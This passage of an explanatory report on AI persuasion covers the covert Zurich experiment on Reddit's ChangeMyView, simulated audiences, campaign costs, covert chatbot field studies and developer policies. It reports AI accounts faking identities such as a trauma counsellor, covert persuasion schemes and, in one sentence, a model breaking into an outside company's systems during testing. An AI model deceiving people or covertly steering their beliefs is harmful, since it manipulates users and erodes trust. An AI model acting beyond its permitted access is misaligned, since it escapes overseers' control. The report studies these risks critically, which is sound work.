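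For every post, the program generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. A researcher checked the winning reply, and the program posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The British experiments also selected among candidate replies, but they used a reward model trained on recorded changes in attitude.

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had been shadow-banned, which hides an account's posts from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The researchers continued with the other 13. Reddit later told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). According to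 the extended abstract, none of the forum's users raised the concern that an AI might have written the comments.

### How often posters awarded a delta

Posters on ChangeMyView can award a delta (∆) for a complete change of mind or for a concession on one point. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that later disappeared from the forum, leaving a sample of 478.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users |
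|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% | 99th |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% | 98th |
| Community style | 9% | 5% to 14% | 88th |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% | |

The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Even among users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year and had already earned 30 deltas, the generic comments ranked in the 96th percentile.

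Using personal data made little difference. If the 478 posts were evenly divided, each version had about 160, and the 95% interval for the gap between personalized and generic comments runs from roughly −7 to +10 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a useful gain or a loss, and it adds little to the controlled tests of personalization. Fine-tuning on successful comments roughly halved the success rate, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. This fits the British experiments, where fine-tuning on successful conversations added almost nothing.

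Leaving out more than half of the posts could have distorted the results, for example if people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts. But it can't easily explain the AI's whole lead over human commenters. The rates in the table imply about 70 deltas. If none of the missing posts had earned a delta, the AI's success rate would still have been 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline.

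The human baseline is a bigger problem. The program randomly assigned posts among the three versions, but not between AI and human commenters. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, and the baseline includes people who wrote only a line or two. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words, and in Tan and colleagues' data longer replies tended to be more persuasive. The extended abstract reports that the results held after adjusting for how quickly a comment appeared, but it doesn't mention adjusting for length or whether the human comments came from the same posts. A fairer test would compare each AI comment with human comments of similar length in the same discussion.

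### From the ethics review to the decision not to publish

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), it called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The committee's advice isn't binding, and the researchers didn't tell the forum's moderators or members about the experiment until they had finished collecting data. Yet the extended abstract says the committee had approved the study. The moderators also complained that the researchers had added personalization without a new ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

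The researchers first messaged the moderators on 17 March 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). The two sides then argued for more than a month, as The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) describes. The researchers wanted to tell members about the experiment themselves. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused. The moderators then complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but would not block publication. The university replied that the project yielded important insights and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal.

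On 26 April, the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members what had happened. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within days, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also said that its committee would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The researchers later apologized to the forum and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

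### Whether realism justified the secrecy

The researchers mainly defended the secrecy as necessary for a realistic test. Earlier experiments had used artificial settings, often with paid participants, and a propagandist would not announce that an AI had written the comments. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin replied in The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. This weakens the case for another experiment, but laboratory results may not hold on a forum. Covert persuasion can also be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views moved them by only 1 percentage point.

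In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators suggested testing persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, as OpenAI had done with its models. That avoids experimenting on members, but a reply to an archived post can't change the original poster's mind, so the test has to rely on judgments of how persuasive the reply is. The Zurich researchers wanted to avoid such artificial measures.

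Their second defence was that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, which they admitted doing. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can justify deception in research, but that researchers should also involve the communities they study.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, gives more specific conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She says researchers may proceed without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, just as research in a school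 needs the school's permission. The moderators said they would have refused. By Hurst's standard, the researchers should not have run the experiment on this forum, however valuable the results.

The invented identities are harder to defend than the secrecy, because the researchers could have hidden the use of AI without them. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers answered that a member of the team had read every comment before it was posted and that none advocated a harmful position. But this means that someone on the team read the false biographies and allowed them to be posted. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she concedes that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

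The researchers also misled the model they used to profile posters. Their prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that these users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

On the question of harm to the forum, the researchers called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible compared with its daily total of about 7,000. Critics worried more about trust, and the research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether members would still believe they were talking with people. The small number of comments does little to address this concern, because members couldn't tell which ones were part of the experiment.

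### Authority, disagreement and invented experience

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used the language model Llama 3.3 to label the rhetorical features of 1,532 of them.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees, corrects or challenges a premise | 93.3% |
| Refers to an outside source, such as a study or law | 74.8% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |
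| Claims authority from first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the poster's identity | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |

At least 65.9% of the comments combined disagreement with some concession, since the shares for disagreement and concession add up to 165.9%. Only 3.9% claimed formal credentials. The accounts mostly presented themselves as people who had seen something first-hand and could also cite a source.

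Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI reversed the usual pattern on the forum. Most human comments in earlier studies made no claim to authority, those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources, and agreement was about as common as disagreement. But those studies covered other discussions, so the topics may explain some of the difference. Jaidka and Ahmed say future work should prioritize comparing the AI comments with human comments from the same discussions.

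The labels are also uncertain. Jaidka and Ahmed themselves checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but for authority and agreement they relied on another study's validation of the same scheme. Some labels seem loosely applied. One of their published examples of a reference to the poster's identity is a general remark about teenagers.

They also looked for appeals to mental shortcuts, such as using a vivid case to suggest that something is common, which the model found in 43.8% of comments. In their summary, they call confirmation bias (here, dismissing evidence against the comment's position) especially prevalent, but in their figures it appears in 24.4% of comments and ranks fifth of the eight shortcuts.

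Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the texts, so none of this shows which features earned deltas. The language model that ran the tournament may have favoured appeals to authority, as the models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* did. If so, its preference as judge partly explains the high rates.

Model-written arguments looked quite different in a simulation that Dönmez and Falenska (2025) describe in *I understand your perspective*. They gave three older models, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, political and social posts that people had written on ChangeMyView before 2016, and told each model it had one chance to change the poster's view. They then used classifiers to look for nine kinds of social intent in the arguments, including sharing knowledge, expressing trust, offering support and pointing out similarities.

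Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Human comments that had earned a delta seldom expressed trust. They had 84% higher odds of sharing knowledge than unsuccessful comments, and 58% higher odds of pointing out similarities. The models' replies had 47% lower odds of sharing knowledge than these successful comments, and 39% lower odds of pointing out similarities.

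In 83 of 100 pairs, most of the paid readers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's view than a human comment that had earned a delta. But the readers could only guess at a stranger's reaction, and no poster saw GPT-3.5's replies. Verma and colleagues, who also used posts from this forum, found that readers preferred human writers to the same model. Readers' preferences are therefore poor evidence of whether GPT-3.5's replies would have changed posters' views on the forum.

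The simulated replies were reassuring and conveyed little knowledge, while the Zurich comments disagreed and cited sources. This comparison is rough because the classifiers and labels measure different things. The Zurich researchers also used stronger models and kept one draft in 16, and either could have changed the style. Language models may not have a single way of arguing on ChangeMyView to compare with the human one.

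### Arguments or false identities?

Because the posters didn't know about the experiment, they couldn't adjust their answers to please the researchers, as participants in a laboratory study might. They had also raised the subjects themselves. But they had come to have their views challenged, which makes them easier to persuade than most people. A delta records that a poster publicly acknowledged a change of view at the time. The researchers didn't measure attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale or how much of any change remained a month later.

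The false identities make the success rate harder to interpret. Someone who reads that a trauma counsellor has often seen a certain pattern gets testimony as well as an argument, and the testimony would be real evidence if it were true. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, about 65% of the comments claimed first-hand experience, which no language model has. The three versions together earned deltas about 15% of the time. That rate is consistent with false testimony doubling the success rate (18% for comments that used it and 9% for the others) or adding nothing (15% for both).

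Comparing deltas for comments with and without such claims wouldn't show whether the claims made comments more persuasive, because the models probably invented experiences more often on personal subjects. Researchers would have to randomly post the same argument with or without the false biography, and they could do that ethically only with people who had agreed to take part.

False identities could also have affected the comparison between the three versions. The personalized version may have invented people who resembled the poster, and the community-style version may have copied the way members talk about their own lives. A full paper could have reported how often each version used false identities, but outsiders can't work this out because the released archive doesn't identify the version behind each comment. They also lack final results, since the researchers wrote the extended abstract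 while the experiment was still running.

The mixture of arguments and false identities matters a great deal for the claim that AI argues better than people, because the program could invent whatever experience suited the post, while an honest human commenter can draw only on their own. It matters less for estimating what a covert campaign could achieve, since a propagandist would have no reason to leave the false identities out.

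## From experiments to persuasion at scale: the misuse argument and the evidence

The Zurich researchers posted 10 to 15 comments a day and read each one first. A propagandist could skip the reading and post thousands. The fear that controllable generation will make such campaigns both larger and more persuasive rests on four assumptions:

1. A language model can reliably vary how it argues and what it argues about.
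2. Feedback from an audience, real or simulated, shows which versions work.
3. A search can use this feedback to find the most persuasive version.
4. Software can deliver that version to very many people at little cost.

Bamberger and colleagues make much the same argument about their own method in the ethics statement of *STATe-of-Thoughts*. They consider STATe particularly capable of manipulation because it can search a large and varied set of good arguments for the one most likely to change what people do. Testing arguments on real or simulated readers could also reveal which rhetorical patterns a given audience is most susceptible to. They warn that someone could use the method to persuade people to vote against their interests, buy unsuitable products or adopt harmful beliefs.

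They still released their code, and the statement also defends research on persuasion. Doctors and public institutions have to persuade people too, and health advice often fails because it ignores patients' particular fears or culture. Better arguments could increase vaccination, charitable giving and voting. Researchers could also use STATe to find patterns associated with emotional abuse and train models to avoid them. This last use is plausible, but none of the experiments with STATe tested it.

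### Control is easy and search is harder

A propagandist needs much less control over a model than an experimenter does, because an argument that departs from its assigned theme biases the experimenter's estimate but may still be useful as propaganda. STATe's arguments usually had the intended structures and themes, and in the British conversations a single paragraph of instructions made the models clearly more persuasive. Models therefore already offer enough control for a campaign.

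The evidence on search is mixed. STATe's targeted arguments beat random ones, but only a language model judged them. Human readers did not prefer AutoPersuade's generated arguments to the good arguments they were based on. Search worked best in the British experiments, but that success depended on good feedback from a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

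Feedback may also not carry over to another model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave several models the information prompt from the British experiments. In their first experiment, the prompt made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which raised support for its position by 19.2 percentage points with it and 18.5 without. The prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Someone relying on the British finding that facts work best would have chosen the wrong instruction for GPT-4.1.

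### Simulated people who believe whatever they hear

Testing messages on real people is slow and expensive, so a propagandist might prefer to test them on a language model that simulates the audience. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. It introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that records a person's stated belief after every message in a conversation, not just at the beginning and end.

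In the experiments with real people, GPT-5 was the persuader. A clustering program sorted 84 participants into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on a scale from 0 to 100. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, and ended about 44 points closer. A program told to form two groups will tend to separate people who moved from people who didn't, so these may not be two distinct kinds of people. Still, the average change in such a conversation can be far from the change in nearly every participant.

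Ordinary simulated people, which are language models told to play someone with a given starting belief, behaved very differently. Moore and colleagues tried a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. This moved the simulated people about 8 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one example, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, a simulated person's belief went from 3 to 92 when the persuader gave no reasons, and stayed at 3 when GPT-5 argued.

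Giving the language model a description of how the person's beliefs were connected didn't help. In one test with this description, a simulated person who was almost certain that felons should not regain the vote moved from 1 to 93 in favour. Another, who started at 99, didn't move when GPT-5 argued against restoring the vote.

These faults would mislead a search for persuasive messages. Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by how much they persuaded each kind of simulated person. Bare repetition, one of the six, came second with the ordinary simulated people and first with those given the description of connected beliefs. A propagandist who optimized messages for such an audience could end up with slogans that have no effect on real readers.

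Moore and colleagues' improved simulator stores the person's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of probabilities that records how each belief depends on others. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into claims and estimates which beliefs each claim affects and how strongly. The program then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

Suppose a simulated person thinks there is a 40% chance that short videos damage attention. The person is 70% confident that social media make people stupid if short videos do damage attention, and 20% confident if they don't. Overall confidence in the conclusion is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. A message that raises the belief about attention from 40% to 60% raises overall confidence to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. Repeating the conclusion adds little evidence for updating the network, and repetition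 came last of the six persuaders with this simulator.

GPT-5.4 rated how human the persuaded party seemed in 50 conversations of each kind. The ordinary simulated people averaged 64.7 out of 100, the improved ones 81.3 and real people 80.0. The improved simulator therefore seemed human in GPT-5.4's ratings, but this doesn't show that it responds to arguments as people do. In a more direct test, Moore and colleagues compared simulated people with real people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the improved simulator and 0.145 for each of the other two. The difference is very small, and the test covered only one proposition and 76 people.

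Nobody has yet shown that messages chosen with the improved simulator persuade people better. If they do, the simulator will be as useful to a manipulator as to a researcher. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and say that anyone using the simulator to optimize persuasion should add safeguards such as human oversight and limits on the strategies allowed.

### What it costs to get someone to listen

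A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and most experiments skip this step by paying people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it.

For the second step, they compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees, and others watched a teacher make the case in a three-minute video. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign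 advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive than the video.

To estimate the cost of the first step, the researchers tried to recruit people for conversations through two advertisements on Meta's platforms. One invited people to chat, and the other offered them $1 to do so. The researchers also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. About 5 in every 100 people were still persuaded after five weeks, so the cost per persuaded person is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05.

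| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, less than 2% of the total cost of conversations that began on Meta. The rest was spent on getting people to talk to the model, so a cheaper model would save a campaign almost nothing.

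The comparison with video depends heavily on how much of the video's effect is assumed to survive outside an experiment, where people can skip or ignore advertisements. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because field experiments tend to find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate them. That reduces the video's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect.

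With the experts' median, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded person, far below the chatbot's. A conversation costs roughly 50 to 75 times as much as a viewing, so to be the cheaper method, the chatbot would have to keep at least 50 times as large a share of its laboratory effect as the video does. That could happen, since someone who answers a chatbot is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did, so it would probably lose some of its effect too. "Persuaded" here means agreeing with a policy in a survey, which is a weaker outcome than changing a vote.

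Conversations are also hard to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at that rate, about 1.1 million would talk to the chatbot and 57,000 would be persuaded. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and conversations with all of them would persuade 5,500. A real campaign might get a lower response, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to trust universities more.

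Newer models have changed the second step. In the first experiment of their 2026 paper, which began in August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that four models raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. The conversations took longer than the video, which may explain part of the gap. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, a model that persuades 50% more people would cut the cost per persuaded person by a third, but it would not make more people answer.

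### Eight weeks of covert argument

Someone who controls a chatbot that people already use doesn't have to buy their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion through such a chatbot in a field experiment with 3,160 people. Their chatbot argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. One group had access to this chatbot for eight weeks and a second group to an unmodified one. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

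Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion by an assistant, and it is reassuring about a chatbot that argues only when its subject comes up. But the 1-point figure is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy, so it doesn't show that covert arguments are weak when people encounter them. If the policy had come up with only one person in ten, a 10-point effect on those people would have produced the same average. A chatbot that steered conversations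 towards its subject might have more effect, though users would also be more likely to notice.

The two effects also had different amounts of time to fade. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, while some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old by then. In the British experiments, more than half of a conversation's effect was gone after a month. The fairest comparison would measure everyone's attitudes again a month or two later.

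About one in six of the covert comments on Reddit earned a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view. This seems to contradict the previous result, but those posters had come to the forum to have their views challenged. Hiding the persuader's purpose may therefore matter less than whether people are open to changing their minds.

### Plenty of output, little sign of an audience

Reports of real campaigns mix up how much a campaign produced, how many people it reached, and how many people it persuaded. The number of posts and the money spent measure output, while views and replies measure reach. Measuring persuasion requires comparing people the campaign reached with similar people it didn't, which almost nobody has done outside an experiment.

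AI persuasion is in use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which describes the experiments with champion debaters, notes that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums.

The foreign influence operations that developers have caught seem to have had almost no audience. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models in influence operations, published in 2024. It covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. He writes that many such operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

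These operations show that a model's ability to write isn't enough to attract readers. They are weaker evidence about what is possible now, because they used much older models than the ones that beat the debaters. The sample is also biased towards failure, because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own service. The operators most likely to succeed may be better at hiding or run open-weight models on their own computers.

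Domestic influence campaigns can also produce large volumes of posts. Tadepalli mentions an investigation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that posts from unknown accounts changed anyone's mind. He is probably right about readers who see one such post, but hundreds of accounts could make an opinion look more common than it is. Counting the people persuaded by a single post would miss that effect.

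According to Tadepalli, campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that these weren't very effective. But advertisements lack the back-and-forth and most of the information that a conversation provides, so their failure is weak evidence of how persuasive chatbots are.

Text messages are closer to the experiments because a voter can reply and the AI can answer. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded to its chatbot. Between 10% and 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

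The companies that sell this service give higher figures. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 5 to 20 of every thousand people contacted would exchange ten or more texts. His company had sent 2.5 million texts in the year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Another company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in its second.

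None of these figures measures persuasion, and the people who chat with a campaign's bot for hours may be its keenest supporters. If each long conversation were as effective as those in Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, with 5 people in 100 still persuaded weeks later, the vendor's figures would imply that a campaign persuades at most one person for every thousand it texts. With the 1.7% response rate, it would persuade one in every 6,000 to 12,000. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research that found ordinary campaign texts have a small effect on whether people vote.

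The texts may be more valuable for feedback. Santalucia says his company is "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". From thousands of replies, a campaign could learn which subjects voters raise and which messages keep them talking, but not which messages change votes. If it optimized for replies, it might learn to provoke people instead of persuading them. To measure persuasion, the campaign could choose at random which voters the chatbot texts, then survey both those who were texted and those who weren't.

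### What the missing evidence can rule out

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were powerful, its effect would have shown in the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, so they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He thinks persuasion is easy in experiments because participants have volunteered their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and tend to trust the AI. Simon also calls persuasiveness the "easy" part (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

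Comparing the polls with the result is a poor test of whether the advertisements persuaded voters. A poll would already reflect any earlier persuasion, so only late changes could produce a gap. A one-point effect would also be undetectable with a four-point polling error. The response rates are much better evidence for the sceptics, because they show directly that few people take up the conversation.

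Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention, between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. But Linch also suspects that experiments understate what models can do, since researchers test older models and can't let them lie freely. One sign of this is that GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones in OpenAI's test, while the Zurich comments reached the 98th. That comparison is shaky because contractors rated the arguments in OpenAI's test, while the original posters awarded the deltas on Reddit.

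Others answer that the effects could be real but hidden. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to be neglecting data and falling behind on advertising. It later emerged that the campaign had invested heavily in digital advertising and worked with Cambridge Analytica, a company that exploited voters' social media data. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms might also become known only later.

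Secrecy can explain why evidence of an effect is missing, but it doesn't show that there was one. The Cambridge Analytica case shows that a campaign can hide its methods, not that they worked. Results are also harder to hide than methods. If AI had moved whole electorates by ten points, as it moves people in experiments, the change would have been hard to overlook even if nobody knew the cause. The evidence so far therefore makes very large effects unlikely but doesn't rule out small ones.

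*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments with voters and British adults, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but notes that shifts this small can matter a great deal in close races. How much AI adds depends on who uses it.

In a hypothetical town, 100,000 voters are split almost evenly between two candidates, and one campaign texts all 50,000 of its opponent's supporters. If 1% of them, or 500 people, have a long conversation and 5% of those change sides, the campaign gains 25 voters and improves its margin by 50 votes. If half of the opponent's supporters regularly use the same AI assistant, its owner could instead have it argue covertly for the other candidate. If this moves 1% of those users, as the covert chatbot did with opinions on an economic policy, 250 people change sides and the margin shifts by 500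 votes.

The second calculation assumes that votes are as easy to change as opinions on a policy, which is doubtful, since people usually care more about their party than about one economic question. It also assumes that nobody notices and that no rival assistant pushes the other way. But it suggests that a weak effect on an existing audience could matter more than a strong effect on the few people who answer a text message. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company that runs a popular assistant, or someone who gains control of it, already has an audience that a campaign would have to win one person at a time.

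## Safeguards: developers' policies, laws and research practice

Any one safeguard will stop some people who misuse language models for persuasion and miss others. A developer can cut off a campaign that texts voters through its commercial model, but has no such control over a propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The owner of a popular assistant could ignore its own rules, so restraining it would take laws and outside scrutiny.

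### Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk

Large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In December 2023, OpenAI included persuasion as one of four categories in its Preparedness Framework. The highest level, "critical", was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. By April 2025, recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

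OpenAI then dropped persuasion as a tracked category. Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe, something people couldn't have caused with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI writes that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. To address persuasion, the company now relies on its rules for models and users, and on investigations of misuse.

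The British experiments measured persuasion quite precisely, so difficulty of measurement can't be the reason to drop the category. A better reason is that no experiment has shown harm close to that scale, and most of the change in people's opinions fades within months. But an effect on voters only has to last until polling day to influence an election, and an election is hard to reverse.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, a label it uses for abilities that don't meet the criteria but deserve further study. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to many of the risks, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that it was not yet clear how the new approach would work in politics.

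Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It also argues against costly extra security for the model's files, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also leaves much of the defence to society, but Google DeepMind still tests its models for the ability.

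However, Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation is high. In the experiments, chatbots changed beliefs substantially for a while, but the clearest change in behaviour was an extra 21p given to charity. For biological weapons and some other risks, Google DeepMind also has a lower threshold, for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no lower threshold for manipulation, so a model that could change the result of a close election might not trigger any special precautions.

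Harmful manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents because of European rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats it as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the code, defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets out risk levels for the other three dangers but not for manipulation, which it says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

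A persuasion test can measure how far a conversation shifts a paid participant's views, but not whether anyone will run a campaign with the model or find an audience for it. Such a test is still useful because monitoring for misuse doesn't measure how persuasive a model is. A new version can be clearly more persuasive than the last, as happened with GPT-4o, and a developer could detect such a jump before release with an experiment like the British ones.

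OpenAI announced another rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons, neither related to persuasion: a new model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and another model had broken into an outside company's systems during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September.

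### What OpenAI forbids campaigns to do

OpenAI's rules for users are stricter about persuasion than its framework is. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services to manipulate or deceive people, impersonate others, campaign, lobby or interfere in elections. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

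OpenAI allows campaigns to use ChatGPT to draft a candidate's speech or suggest themes for it. They may not use it to generate campaign texts, emails or comments in bulk, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to voters. Individualized messages are forbidden even if a person reviews each one. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

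These rules restrict volume and delivery more than persuasiveness, which makes sense if reaching people is the harder part of a campaign. They would prohibit the AI text-message services that some American campaigns use, if those services ran on OpenAI's models. But the definition of campaigning has a gap. A chatbot that urged residents to support the Sunday closure would be campaigning if the town held a referendum on it, but not if the council made the decision, although it might still break the rules on lobbying or deception.

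OpenAI enforces the rules by monitoring its services and closing accounts, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). In January 2024, it banned a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him, but the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, which OpenAI's ban would not cover (The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*).

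A developer can't monitor a model that someone else runs privately. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests before releasing the model's files, but Google DeepMind warns that people who have the files may be able to remove such safeguards. Privately run models can also be persuasive, as the small Llama model was in the British experiments once a reward model chose its replies.

Many commercial services also don't allow prefilling, so people can't use them for step-by-step control like STATe's. This does little to prevent propaganda, because a propagandist can still set the strategy with an ordinary instruction and leave out any instruction to stay accurate. A commercial model is harder to misuse in this way if it has learned to resist misleading requests, as GPT-5.2 usually did with conspiracy theories.

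### The European ban on manipulation

Laws can reach people whom a developer can't, including the developer itself. The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, the ban applies only when four conditions are met:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
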